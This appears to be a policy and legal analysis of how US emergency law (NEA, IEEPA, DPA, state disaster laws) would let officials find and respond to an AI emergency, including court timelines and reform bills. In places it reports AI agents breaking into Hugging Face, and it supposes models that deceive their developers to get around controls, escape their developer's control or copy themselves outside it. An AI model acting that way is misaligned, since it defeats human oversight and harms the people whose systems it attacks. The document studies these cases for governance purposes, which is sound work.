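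Judges are much more willing to decide whether a statute authorizes what officials did after the declaration. The law Trump used for the wall covers military construction "necessary to support such use of the armed forces". Judge Haywood Gilliam ruled in December 2019 that the wall did not qualify because it mainly helped a civilian agency, and the Ninth Circuit agreed in October 2020. Neither court needed to decide whether there was an emergency.

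Three lower courts likewise ruled against the tariffs but left the declared emergencies in place. The Court of International Trade took no position on whether the tariffs were wise and held that IEEPA did not permit them. A day later, Judge Rudolph Contreras in Washington ruled that IEEPA authorized no tariffs at all. In August 2025, the Federal Circuit ruled seven to four against the tariffs on the narrower ground that IEEPA did not authorize tariffs so sweeping.

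A judge may examine the facts more closely when the statute contains a test. In October 2025 Judge Karin Immergut blocked Trump from deploying the National Guard in Portland, Oregon, under a law that applies when the president cannot enforce federal law with regular forces. She found his determination "simply untethered to the facts". An appeals panel gave Trump more deference, but the full court set the panel's ruling aside. IEEPA similarly requires a threat to have a substantial foreign source, so a judge might examine the president's finding on that point too.

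Title I of the DPA lets the president judge the danger, so the developer should spend little time disputing it and instead argue that the act does not cover a halt order.

### Who could sue

To sue in federal court, a plaintiff needs standing, which means a concrete injury that the order caused and that a ruling could remedy.

- **The developer** has standing, because the order stops its work.
- **The cloud company** has standing as well, but little reason to sue, given its protection from liability.
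- **Customers** would have standing if they lost a service they used, as the videomakers did in the TikTok litigation. A software company that had built its product on the withdrawn model would have a similar claim.
- **States** could sue over their own losses, as twelve did over tariffs. A public university that used the model for research would be the obvious example.
- **Investors** usually cannot sue over harm to a company whose shares they own.
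- **Members of Congress** usually cannot sue because they lost a vote or disagree with the president. When the House sued over the money for the border wall, a trial judge ruled that it lacked standing. An appeals court partly disagreed in 2020, but the Supreme Court erased that decision after the case became moot.

Indirect losses are often not enough to give a plaintiff standing to sue. El Paso County, Texas, won its challenge to the border emergency in the trial court, but the Fifth Circuit reversed in December 2020 because the county's claims of lost tax revenue and a damaged reputation did not give it standing.

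A plaintiff with standing also needs a law that allows the suit. In July 2019 the Supreme Court voted five to four to let Trump spend other military money on the wall, because the groups suing him probably had no right to enforce the budget law they relied on. The developer would be in a better position, since courts have long heard suits from companies challenging government orders directed at them. It would sue the commerce secretary, as the steel companies did in 1952, because courts are very reluctant to issue orders to a president.

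### Thirty days against the court calendar

The table counts days from the order that caused the harm. For the border wall, that order was the Defense Department's approval of $3.6 billion in construction money on September 3, 2019, almost seven months after Trump declared the emergency.

| Case | Order | First ruling against the government | Did it stop the government? | Supreme Court decision on legality |
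|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steel mills | April 8, 1952 | 22 days | No; an appeals court suspended it the same day | 55 days |
| Border wall | September 3, 2019 | 38 days, in a suit filed that February | No; the injunction came in December, and an appeals court lifted it in January | None; Biden ended the emergency first |
| Tariffs on most countries | April 2, 2025 | 56 days | No; an appeals court suspended it the next day | 324 days |

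If the president signed a 30-day halt order on March 1, 2027, it would expire on March 31. If the courts moved as fast as they did in the steel case, the developer would win its first ruling on March 23 and the Supreme Court would decide on April 25. If they moved as fast as they did in the tariff case, the first ruling would come on April 26 and the Supreme Court's in January 2028. In all three cases, the government kept doing what the first judge had ruled unlawful until its appeal was decided.

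Courts can act faster when a plaintiff asks for a temporary restraining order, which lasts up to 14 days and needs only a short hearing. Immergut blocked the Portland deployment six days after Oregon sued. In the TikTok case, Judge Nichols ruled hours before the ban on new downloads was due to begin. The Commerce Department had announced that ban in advance, whereas the halt order would take effect within a day.

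The government would have the advantage at that first hearing. A judge weighs the plaintiff's chance of winning, the harm to each side and the public interest. On April 9, 1952, the day after Truman seized the steel mills, Judge Alexander Holtzoff refused to issue a restraining order. Three weeks later a different judge ruled for the companies. A judge who had just read about break-ins at two hospital companies might be as cautious as Holtzoff, particularly if the government's evidence was secret. A final judgment could then take months. In Anthropic's case, the final judgment in San Francisco came almost six months after the Pentagon's formal determination.

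A successful plaintiff may also win protection only for itself. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court held that judges generally cannot block a policy for people who are not part of the lawsuit. If the president halted training at five developers and one of them sued and won, the other four might have to keep their training paused or bring their own cases.

A late ruling helps an AI developer much less than it helped importers, who could seek refunds of the tariffs they had paid. A developer cannot recover a month in which its competitors kept training, and would probably get no compensation for it.

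A ruling in May would come too late for the March order, but it could prevent a third or fourth one, and other developers would learn from it whether they had to obey. Courts normally dismiss a case once the order at issue has expired, but they make an exception for disputes that end too quickly to be litigated and are likely to recur. The developer could use that exception if the president had renewed the halt or threatened to. If the president issued only one order and let it expire, a court might never decide whether it was lawful, and the next president could try the same thing.

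## When the president declines to declare an emergency

The law leaves it to the president to decide whether an AI danger amounts to an emergency, so a president can look at the evidence, conclude that it does not, and do nothing. The NEA's rules on publication, reporting and renewal apply only if the president declares an emergency. If the president declines, the public may never learn that anyone raised the question.

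### Why nobody can compel a declaration

Under the NEA, the president "is authorized to declare" a national emergency. The powers in IEEPA "may be exercised" if the president declares one, and the DPA's main powers are worded similarly. None of the three laws requires the president to decide whether an emergency exists.

Courts order officials to act only when the law clearly requires them to. In *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004), environmental groups complained that a federal agency was failing to protect wild land from off-road vehicles. The Supreme Court held that people can sue over an agency's inaction only when the agency has failed to take a specific step that the law requires. A hospital company that sued to make the president declare an AI emergency could not point to such a step.

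A suit against the president would be weaker still. People usually challenge federal agencies under the Administrative Procedure Act, but the Supreme Court held in *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992) that the president is not an agency under that law. In *Dalton v. Specter* (1994), it held that courts cannot review a decision that Congress has left to the president's discretion.

A statute can limit an official's freedom to decline to act. The Clean Air Act says that the head of the Environmental Protection Agency "shall" set standards for pollution from new cars if, in that official's judgment, it endangers public health or welfare. When the agency gave policy reasons for not deciding whether greenhouse gases met that test, the Supreme Court ruled in *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007) that its reasons had to come from the statute. Congress could write an AI law the same way, and the duty would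 be easier to enforce against an agency head than against the president.

Political pressure may not work either. In 2021 members of Congress introduced a bill that would have required Joe Biden to declare a climate emergency, but it never passed. In August 2023 a Weather Channel interviewer asked him about declaring one, and he replied that "practically speaking" he already had. He had not published a declaration or named a statute, so his answer had no legal effect.

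### The White House position in late 2026

CBS News reported in *Trump vows to form "AI Force"* that Trump, in a September post, called the fear that superintelligence could threaten human existence a hoax. He promised not to "hinder or stifle" the industry, and said that the government could look for "BAD" through the existing criminal and civil justice system. The same month, Axios quoted him as saying that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART" president. Under emergency law, the president is close to being the only guardrail.

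The administration's written policy also avoids compulsion. The June order on AI and cybersecurity, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), makes the NSA's director responsible for deciding which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Under section 3(c), nothing in that part of the order authorizes mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models.

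The NSA director's designation is the closest thing the government has to an expert finding about a dangerous model, but it gives the government no compulsory powers. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that making participation voluntary could leave gaps if major developers declined to take part.

On September 29, Trump signed an accord with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. The companies committed to four layers of safeguards, which The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes at length:

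- internal controls that monitor what models can do and stop them from hacking into other systems
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

The accord is voluntary, and Trump described it as "morally binding". None of the four layers includes a duty to tell the government about a dangerous model, though the signers accepted that it "may make sense" to turn the measures into law later. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that, at the signing, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

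Arnold & Porter points out that a company that breaks the public promises it made in the accord could still face a claim for unfair or deceptive practices, or action by the Securities and Exchange Commission if it misled investors. Those cases would come after the harm and punish the company for its statements about safety, not for the danger itself.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that coordinates the government's work on AI. ETV Bharat's *Trump Confirms National Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton As New AI Czar* (2026) reprints his post. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff,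 Susie Wiles.

The Force's mandate is to keep America ahead in AI and protect Americans' interests. It has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and the federal government's role, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*. If the 120 days began with the announcement, the report is due around February 1, 2027. Clayton, a corporate lawyer by background, told The Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high".

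The four leaders could advise Trump to declare an emergency, but the announcement gives them no power to find that one exists. The group excludes the secretaries of homeland security, energy and health, who have their own emergency powers, and the commerce secretary, who runs the system for rated orders to industry. Intelligence agencies may gain influence through Clayton. Outlook India's *Trump Names Jay Clayton To Lead New ‘Super Intelligence Force’ On AI* cites a Washington Post report that the agencies wanted a larger role in evaluating advanced models.

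Members of the Force met the accord's signers on December 3, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The companies agreed to hire an external auditor and form an internal monitoring team by December 31, and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by January 31, 2027. So some of the accord's main safeguards were not yet in place more than two months after the signing.

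The administration has sometimes acted more forcefully than this record suggests. In June, for example, it used export controls to make Anthropic suspend foreign access to two models. The Justice Department has also set up a task force on crimes involving advanced AI, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump vows to back US states looking to build AI-driven wealth*. A president who rejects the idea of an AI emergency may still be willing to use other powers against an AI company.

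### Cabinet officials with their own emergency powers

Several officials can make a narrower finding. The table shows their main powers as they stand in December 2026.

| Official and law | Required finding | What it allows | How long it lasts | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homeland security secretary, Cyber Response and Recovery Act | A significant cyber incident has happened or is imminent, and ordinary resources are probably not enough | Federal coordination of help and spending from a special fund | 120 days, renewable | Expires in November 2028 |
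| Energy secretary, Federal Power Act section 202(c) | An emergency in the electricity supply, such as a shortage | Orders to generate, deliver or transmit power | Until the emergency ends; 90 days at a time if the order conflicts with environmental law | Permanent |
| Energy secretary, Federal Power Act section 215A | The president has identified a grid security emergency in writing | Orders to protect or restore the grid | 15 days, renewable | Permanent |
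| Health secretary, Public Health Service Act section 319 | A disease or disorder presents a public health emergency, or one otherwise exists | Grants, emergency spending and some flexibility in federal rules | 90 days, renewable | Permanent |

The homeland security secretary's power to declare a significant incident fits an AI attack best. The legal definition includes demonstrable harm to the economy or to public health, so a wave of hacks against hospitals would probably qualify. The secretary must consult the national cyber director and cannot delegate the decision. But the declaration mainly releases money from a fund to help victims, for which Congress provided $100 million over five years. The secretary cannot use it to order a developer to shut down the model behind the attack.

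The energy secretary has stronger powers over a narrower group of companies. Since May 2025, Chris Wright has repeatedly used section 202(c) to keep aging power plants open, which suggests that officials can interpret "emergency" broadly when the president approves. During a winter storm in January 2026, his department let the Texas grid operator call on backup generators at data centers to free up electricity for other users. An order cutting power to a laboratory because its model was dangerous would be much harder to justify, since the law concerns the supply of electricity.

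Section 215A covers malicious electronic attacks on the grid, which would seem to include an AI attack, but the energy secretary can't use it until the president makes a written determination. A president who declined to declare a national emergency could also withhold that determination.

The health secretary's power to declare a public health emergency would matter if someone used an AI model to cause an outbreak. The opioid crisis showed the limits of this power in 2017. Trump's own opioid commission called for an emergency declaration, and in August he said that the crisis was an emergency, but he never declared one under the National Emergencies Act. In October the acting health secretary declared a public health emergency instead. This gave access to an emergency fund, which held about $57,000.

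The president can also obstruct all of these officials, because they are political appointees whom the president can fire. A secretary would take a considerable risk by announcing an AI emergency after the president had called the danger a hoax. The laws let secretaries act without a presidential declaration, but in practice they don't protect a secretary who defies the president.

### Governors and state reporting laws

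Governors do not answer to the president, and state law can give them broad powers. In July 2019, Louisiana's governor declared an emergency after hackers attacked several school systems, which allowed the National Guard's computer specialists to help.

Texas law is especially relevant to a developer with a data center there. It defines a disaster to include a "cybersecurity event", and covers imminent threats as well as actual damage. After declaring a disaster, the governor may "commandeer or use any private property" if necessary to cope with it, but the state must pay compensation. The president no longer has a comparable seizure power under the DPA, so on paper the governor has a clearer way to take control of a data center in Texas.

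Nobody appears to have used that power against an AI company. The developer would argue that Texas was interfering with interstate commerce and, if the Pentagon relied on the model, with national defense. The governor also would have no authority over copies running in Virginia. Politics could be a larger obstacle, because states compete for data centers. Hindustan Times reported that in November Trump called data centers "GOLD" and offered to work with states that wanted to become rich from them.

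California and New York have focused on getting information from developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow safety frameworks. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026), they must also report an incident within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Developers have 15 days to report other critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which may pass the reports to the federal government. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, sets a 72-hour reporting deadline.

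California's definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. Several of its categories, including loss of control, require death or injury. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without injuring anyone, so those categories would not have covered the attack. Another category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only outside a test designed to provoke such behavior and only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A dispute over whether an incident meets those conditions could outlast the 15-day reporting deadline.

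The reporting laws give a governor evidence, but they do not authorize an order to stop training. Trump could try to weaken these laws. In December 2025 he told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. Zhang and colleagues point out that a president generally cannot override such laws without an act of Congress.

### Congress can make the finding itself

Congress can determine that a danger exists without waiting for the president to do so. A 2017 law required sanctions on anyone who made a significant deal with Russia's arms industry, but let the president determine which deals were significant. Turkey received a Russian air defense system in July 2019, and Trump imposed no sanctions under the law for more than a year. In the defense policy bill of December 2020, Congress declared the purchase a significant transaction and gave the president 30 days to impose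 sanctions. Trump imposed them on December 14, three days after the Senate passed the bill. He later vetoed the bill.

An AI law could work the same way. Congress could find that a named model endangered critical infrastructure and require the commerce secretary to restrict it. Singling out one company would raise constitutional objections, so it would be safer to write a general test and name an official to apply it. Trump would probably veto either version. Democrats are planning measures for January that include independent safety assessments and liability rules, according to Hindustan Times, but these would not necessarily establish who can find that an emergency exists.

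A president can also ignore a mandatory law for a while. The law requiring ByteDance to sell TikTok set a deadline of January 19, 2025. The next day Trump told the Justice Department not to enforce it for 75 days, and he later extended the delay several times. A law that let injured companies sue would be harder for a president to block, because its enforcement would not depend entirely on the president.

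### Which AI emergencies would have no certifier

If a hostile state's AI attacked American networks and the president declined to declare an emergency, the government could still use many other powers. The homeland security secretary could declare a significant cyber incident, and the energy and health secretaries could respond if the attack caused blackouts or an outbreak. The Treasury could sanction the attackers under the cyber emergency declared in 2015, provided the president did not end it or block the sanctions. No single official would be in charge of the whole emergency.

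An American AI system that escaped its developer's control would be a harder case. If it damaged hospitals or power companies, the same secretaries could help the victims and a governor could declare a disaster. Apart from a governor with seizure powers like those in Texas, none of these officials clearly has the power to take control of the system. If it had deceived its developer but had not yet attacked anyone, the homeland security secretary could not declare an incident unless a specific attack was imminent. California might receive a report but have no power to stop the next training run.

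If a jump in capability appears only in test results, only the president could certify it as an emergency, unless Congress passed a new law. The homeland security secretary needs a specific incident, and a model's ability to break into banks would not count as one. A governor would have to show an imminent threat of damage, which is difficult if the model is still inside the company. The NSA director could classify the model as a covered frontier model, but the developer could release it anyway.

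A similar situation arose at the start of December, after AI companies told the government about discoveries that affect the security of some encryption now in use. On December 2 the NSA, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the national cyber director's office said in a joint statement that the discoveries did not present "an immediate and widespread threat", as Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds*. The same day, the NSA urged the operators of the government's most sensitive networks to speed up their move to stronger encryption. It called the discoveries, together with possible advances in quantum computing, a "significant threat", according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*.

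The two assessments are compatible, since a weakness can be serious without being immediately usable everywhere. But "immediate and widespread" is not the legal test for a national emergency, and the joint statement was not a finding under any emergency statute. If the agencies had reached the opposite conclusion, they could only have issued a warning.

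## Whether a presidential monopoly on the finding is acceptable

Cabinet secretaries and governors can declare narrower emergencies, but only the president can find that AI has caused a national one. Whether that monopoly is acceptable depends partly on what could replace it, and its best-known academic defenders think very little could.

### The case for the president

*Crisis Governance in the Administrative State*, by Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, law professors at Chicago and Harvard, argues that legislatures and courts "come too late" to a modern crisis. Posner and Vermeule based their argument on the September 11 attacks and the 2008 financial crisis, not on AI. They take the idea from Carl Schmitt, a German jurist of the 1920s who later joined the Nazi Party, but leave out his more abstract claims.

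Members of Congress have little reason to prepare for a crisis before it starts. Nobody knows yet whom an emergency law will help or hurt, so no party pushes hard for one. Once the crisis starts, hundreds of members working through committees and two chambers cannot keep up with events, and judges get involved even later. The executive therefore responds first, with whatever old statutes it has. In 2008, the Federal Reserve rescued the insurer AIG under a 1932 law that allowed loans, by structuring what was in effect a purchase as a loan. A president who used the Defense Production Act of 1950 against a runaway AI agent would be adapting an old law in much the same way.

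The first of four arguments for letting the president alone declare an AI emergency is speed. After September 11, the Bush administration closed American airspace at once, while Congress took a week to authorize the use of force. An AI emergency could move as quickly. If a company loses control of AI that does its own research, Wasil and colleagues want the government to halt the work, secure the model's weights and assemble experts within 48 hours of noticing the signs.

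The president also has access to secret intelligence. Posner (2013), in *Deference to the Executive in the United States After September 11*, points out that good policy in an emergency often depends on information the government must keep secret, and that Congress and the courts normally work in the open. The evidence for an AI emergency might be an unpatched software flaw or an intercepted message about a plan to steal a model.

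Voters also know whom to hold responsible. Posner argues that a president can hide the details of a security policy but can't hide its results, because the public can see whether attacks happen. When Congress fails to act, its 535 members share the blame.

The president already has powers to act on a finding that a model is dangerous. A panel of scientists could reach the same finding, but it could not order a cloud company to do anything.

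This case is more modest than it may sound. Posner says nobody thinks the executive should be completely unconstrained, and that defenders of Bush's policies mostly wanted the president to have the benefit of the doubt in the short term. Their argument is also about how far Congress and the courts should defer to a president who acts, so it does not justify a president who sees the evidence and does nothing.

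### The case against

Elizabeth Goitein, who directs the Brennan Center's work on liberty and national security, accepts in *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule* (2025) that presidents need some emergency powers because Congress cannot always respond in time. In her view, those powers are for sudden, unexpected crises that require immediate action, and they should last only until the crisis passes or Congress can deal with it. The NEA does not define an emergency or require evidence of one, so a president can instead use a declaration to get around Congress.

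Goitein counts nine national emergencies that Trump declared in the first eight months of his second term, compared with 11 in Biden's four years. Her nine appear to include the three drug-trafficking orders that could instead count as extensions of the border emergency. Excluding them would leave six, still about three times Biden's rate.

The types of emergency have also changed. Apart from emergencies declared to impose sanctions under IEEPA, presidents declared only five under the NEA before 2019, all after sudden events such as Hurricane Katrina. Goitein dates the change to Trump's declaration over the border wall, about which he told reporters, "I didn't need to do this." In 2022, Biden similarly tried to use an emergency power to forgive student loans after Congress had failed to pass a law on them, but the Supreme Court blocked him. A future president of either party could be tempted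 to declare an AI emergency for similar reasons.

A president can declare an emergency with very little factual support. Trump declared one over fentanyl from Canada, but Steil, in *What is an “International Emergency,” and Who Gets to Decide?*, reports that less than 0.1 percent of the fentanyl seized in the United States from 2022 to 2024 was found at the northern border.

Goitein also thinks the checks on a president are weak. House leaders have blocked votes on Trump's emergencies. In several cases about the Alien Enemies Act of 1798, which lets a president deport people from an enemy nation during a war, judges concluded that they could interpret the law but had to accept Trump's account of the facts.

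A declaration can also encourage a president to claim powers that no statute grants. When Trump took over Washington's police force in 2025, the law limited his control to 30 days unless Congress extended it. He said he would declare a national emergency to keep control, although none of the 137 powers that a declaration makes available covers the city's police. A president might similarly assume that declaring an AI emergency was enough to stop a training run.

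Most of this criticism concerns emergencies that were not real. With AI, there is also the opposite danger, that the president may ignore a real one. Pozen and Scheppele (2020), in *Executive Underreach, in Pandemics and Otherwise*, use "underreach" for cases in which a national leader does far too little about a true threat, with COVID-19 as their main example. The pandemic was a useful test for theories of presidential power, as Posner (2020) recognized in *The Executive Unbound, Pandemic Edition* within days of the national emergency declaration. It was also a hard case for deference to the president, which achieves little when the president is doing too little.

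A presidential monopoly on the finding could be more dangerous with AI than with a virus. Hospitals noticed COVID-19 regardless of what the federal government said, and governors could close schools on their own authority. A dangerous model might exist only on one company's computers, where no governor or hospital could see it. If the president dismissed the danger as a hoax, no other official could declare a national emergency.

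### False alarms and missed alarms

Goitein worries more about false alarms, while the argument from speed rests on the assumption that a slow response is the greater danger. The evidence on AI supports each position in different circumstances.

A false alarm about AI could delay a developer's work by a month, waste well over $100 million in computing time, and let a president punish a company he disliked. It would also make the next alarm less believable. Posner and Vermeule (2007) explain in *The Credible Executive* that the public has no simple way to tell a well-meaning president from an ill-meaning one, because both give the same plausible reasons. Voters who distrust the president will withhold powers they would want a trustworthy president to have. A doubtful AI emergency in 2027 could therefore make it harder for a later president to respond to a real one.

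Missed alarms have also done harm. Comparing the two crises, Posner and Vermeule note that officials had long understood that al Qaeda could launch a devastating attack and that trouble in the mortgage market could cause a financial collapse. But they could not persuade elected leaders to spend much on either danger. With AI, some of the damage might be permanent. Wasil and colleagues point out that if a foreign government stole a model's weights, nobody could get them back.

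The harm from a false alarm depends heavily on how much the president does in response. A two-week halt that proved unnecessary would probably do less harm than the theft of a model that could break into banks. But a year-long emergency covering the whole AI industry would be much harder to excuse if the danger turned out to be imaginary.

Changing who decides would usually reduce one kind of mistake and increase the other. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the president and an expert panel each miss 30 percent of real emergencies and declare an emergency in 10 percent of cases where there is none, and that they make their mistakes independently.

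| Who can certify an emergency | Real emergencies missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| The president alone | 30% | 10% |
| Either the president or the panel | 9% | 19% |
| Only the president and the panel together | 51% | 1% |

Giving the panel a veto would nearly eliminate false alarms but would miss half of the real emergencies. Letting the panel certify an emergency on its own would have the opposite effect. In practice both improvements would be smaller, because a president who appointed the panel would probably choose people who shared his opinions and would tend to make the same mistakes.

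Most proposals to reform emergency powers give somebody a veto, which makes sense when presidents use those powers for border walls and tariffs. But a veto alone would not help if a president refused to act on an AI emergency.

### What the White House would know

The argument from secret intelligence depends on the president knowing more than anyone else. Wasil and colleagues found in July 2024 that this was often untrue of AI. A developer's own researchers are among the first to notice a dangerous ability or an unexpected trend. Government testers saw new models only if the companies chose to let them.

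Wasil and colleagues recommended that officials interview researchers at the three to five leading developers about once a month. They also wanted the government to place auditors inside the companies, as it places resident inspectors at nuclear power plants, and to set up an emergency unit and a hotline with staff who could recognize an AI threat.

Their paper is now more than two years old, and the government no longer receives the reports that Biden required. Its new sources of information are the NSA's voluntary tests, California's incident reports, and the outside evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit, who would not be federal inspectors. An official who wanted the facts about an unreleased model would still depend mostly on the developer's cooperation, or on a subpoena that takes time to enforce.

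Developers don't always know what their own models are doing, though. OpenAI took nine days to trace the attack on Hugging Face to its own agents, and Hugging Face had noticed the intrusion first. A government that monitored the victims' networks well might have found out sooner than OpenAI.

The White House has a clearer advantage when the threat comes from abroad. In one of Wasil and colleagues' scenarios, American intelligence agencies detect signs that a foreign state knows about a powerful new model and may try to steal it. The developer could not learn this by testing the model. Federal agencies may also be better at judging what a discovery means for everyone else. The NSA and other agencies made this kind of judgment about the encryption discoveries in December.

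Posner's argument about secrecy is therefore fairly strong for foreign theft or a foreign attack, but weak for an American model that has become dangerous in its developer's laboratory. The important secrets there belong to the company, so the president would mostly be repeating what the company had told the government.

### Whether later correction comes in time

Defenders of the monopoly can accept that a president will sometimes be wrong, provided that voters, judges or Congress correct the mistake later. After September 11 the correction was slow. According to Posner, nobody disputes that the courts gave the executive a nearly free pass for at least the first five to seven years of the conflict with al Qaeda. The Supreme Court did not rule on the merits of the president's detention powers until 2004, and its best-known rulings against the administration came in 2006 and 2008. Those rulings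 gave the detainees more legal process but did not order anyone's release.

Congress has been slow too. The U.S. House of Representatives passed *Relating to a national emergency by the President on February 1, 2025* (2026), its resolution to end the emergency over Canada, 375 days after Trump declared it.

However, when Goitein wrote, Trump was losing many of the court cases over his emergency powers, and the Supreme Court has since agreed that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs. Correction by the courts works reasonably well when a policy lasts for years and the government can refund its costs. It works badly for a 30-day order to an AI developer, since the first rulings in comparable cases took three to eight weeks and the government usually continued the challenged action during its appeal.

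Elections are a weaker check on a president's decisions about AI than on those about terrorism. Posner argues that voters can judge a president by results. But if a president stopped a training run because of secret tests and no disaster followed, voters could not tell whether he had prevented one. A president who ignored the same tests could get through the next election if, by luck, no disaster happened before it. Trump cannot run for a third term, so his party would have more to fear from voters than he would.

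If the president fails to declare a real emergency, the mistake might not be corrected until the disaster happens. Nobody can sue over a declaration that the president never made, and Congress would have to pass a new law, probably over a veto. The checks that matter most for AI are those that apply before or when an order is issued, and current law has the fewest checks at those stages.

### Whether anyone else would be less political

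Congress is not obviously a better judge. Both Democratic and Republican House majorities have blocked votes on ending emergencies when the president belonged to their party.

Developers have a financial interest in whether the President finds an emergency. A company could exaggerate the danger of a rival's model or play down the danger of its own, and the leading companies would gain if an emergency kept smaller competitors from catching up.

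Judges are more independent, but they depend on the evidence that the parties bring them. According to a critical review published by the Brennan Center, Posner and Vermeule think that courts should defer to the executive in a crisis, because courts are more likely to make mistakes then and the executive is not. They also think that the government has little "slack", or inefficiency, left to remove, so almost any gain in security must reduce liberty. The reviewer doubted that the government had already found and removed every inefficiency. If it has not, asking a president to show the evidence might improve the decision as well as limit his power.

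An independent agency seems the most promising alternative, but it may not act independently in a crisis. The Federal Reserve is legally independent of the president, yet it worked closely with the Treasury throughout the 2008 financial crisis. Posner also doubts that controls inside the executive branch would work. He thinks it is a fatal mistake to assume that a president's subordinates can bind him when he believes being bound is against his interests.

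Yet Posner and Vermeule's earlier article, *The Credible Executive*, shows that presidents sometimes have good reasons to bind themselves. They suggest that a well-meaning president can prove his good faith by appointing independent commissions, bringing in members of the other party, or opening his decisions to inspection. Franklin Roosevelt gave up some control when he put two prominent Republicans, Henry Stimson and Frank Knox, in charge of the War and Navy departments. Both would have known enough from the inside to raise the alarm if his strategy had strayed too far from what they saw as the public interest.

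The final decision is unavoidably political because it involves deciding how much risk the country should accept and who should pay to reduce it, and an elected president is a reasonable person to make it. But whether a model broke into a bank's network during a test is a factual question, and engineers can answer it with much less reason to please voters. It would be better for a technical body to establish and publish the facts and for the president to choose the response. Present law does not require this separation.

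### Automatic expiry

Representatives Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, and Steve Cohen, a Tennessee Democrat, reintroduced the ARTICLE ONE Act on August 20, 2026. The bill would end most new national emergencies after 30 days unless Congress passed a joint resolution approving them. *Rep. Roy & Rep. Cohen Introduce Bipartisan ARTICLE ONE Act* (2026), from Roy's office, cites emergency powers during the pandemic, while *Congressmen Cohen and Roy Reintroduce Bipartisan ARTICLE ONE Act* (2026), from Cohen's office, criticizes an emergency that has lasted since the Carter administration.

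A House committee approved an earlier version of the bill in September 2024, but it never became law. The new version, H.R. 10132, was with three House committees in late August, according to PolicySoup's *To provide for congressional approval of national emergency declarations* (2026). It will expire on January 3 unless Congress passes it first.

The text, U.S. House of Representatives' *ARTICLE ONE Act* (2026), contains several rules that would matter for AI:

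- Congress would approve the emergency and also the particular powers the president had named, and members could strike a power from the list.
- Committees would have ten days to act, and limits on debate would prevent a Senate filibuster.
- If Congress did not approve the emergency, the president could not declare another over "the same circumstances" for the rest of his term.
- The president would have to send congressional leaders a written description of the circumstances and an estimate of how long the emergency would last.
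- If an attack or another emergency physically prevented Congress from meeting, the 30 days would start when it next met.

The bill's great merit is that an emergency would end if Congress did nothing, whereas today it continues. This matters because, as Posner and Vermeule observe, Congress passes laws such as the NEA in moments of anger at a president and then loses the will to enforce them. Protect Democracy's *The ARTICLE ONE Act*, an explanation of the previous version, notes that opponents of an emergency now need enough votes to override a veto. Under the bill, supporters would need the votes to continue the emergency.

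Requiring Congress to approve an emergency within 30 days would not slow the president during that period. It would be less useful against short orders, because a 30-day halt order would end before Congress had to decide. A quarrelsome Congress might also let the declaration lapse while the emergency was still real. After September 11, Congress authorized the use of force within a week but took 45 days to pass the new surveillance powers in the Patriot Act.

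The bill also has a large gap for AI threats from abroad, because it exempts emergencies that use only IEEPA. The 30-day limit would apply if the president also invoked another emergency power, such as calling up reservists. But a president could keep the IEEPA exemption by declaring two separate emergencies, as Bush did in September 2001 for different reasons. The bill also would not affect rated orders under the DPA, which do not require an emergency declaration, although H.R. 7688 would require one. If Congress passed both bills, a president who used the DPA against an AI developer would need Congress's approval within 30 days.

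### A required technical finding

Congress could require every AI declaration to include a written finding from a named technical office, such as the NSA's model testers, describing what the model did, how the testers knew, how confident they were, and whether any of them disagreed. Truman faced a similar problem after the Second World War, when he had to convince the public of a Soviet threat it could not evaluate. According to Posner and Vermeule, he gained credibility by working with Arthur Vandenberg, a Republican senator and former isolationist, and accepted less freedom of action in return. A technical finding could likewise make an AI declaration more credible while limiting the president's freedom of action.

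This requirement could cause delays. Testers who already had access to the model might write a short finding in a day, but they might need weeks for a model they had never seen. Congress could allow the president to act first and publish the finding within, say, 72 hours, with any details that would help attackers in a classified annex. The president could still pressure the testers, who would work for him, but other experts could later check the published finding and embarrass anyone who had signed a false one. The law should also require the office to publish its finding when the president decides not to act, so that the rule discourages ignoring a real emergency as well as declaring a false one.

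### A narrow trigger for AI

Congress could also define an AI emergency in advance. The law might require a named official to order a developer to suspend a model for up to 14 days and preserve the logs if the model breaks into other people's computers without the developer's instructions, or copies itself outside the developer's control. In a case that fitted the definition, this would be the fastest arrangement, since nobody would have to argue about what the law allowed. It would also be the most direct way to deal with a president who preferred to do nothing, particularly if an injured company could sue to enforce the duty.

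Posner gives the best reason for caution. He argues that fixed rules suit frequent events, such as speeding, because lawmakers can learn from many cases and a good rule will be used often enough to justify the effort of writing it. New and unusual events call for broader standards and more judgment, and AI emergencies belong in this group. A trigger based on computing power would cover harmless large models and miss dangerous small ones, and developers might train just below the limit, as tax lawyers design shelters around the tax code. Congress eventually dealt with tax shelters by adding a general ban on bad-faith avoidance, and an AI law could likewise combine a rule with a standard.

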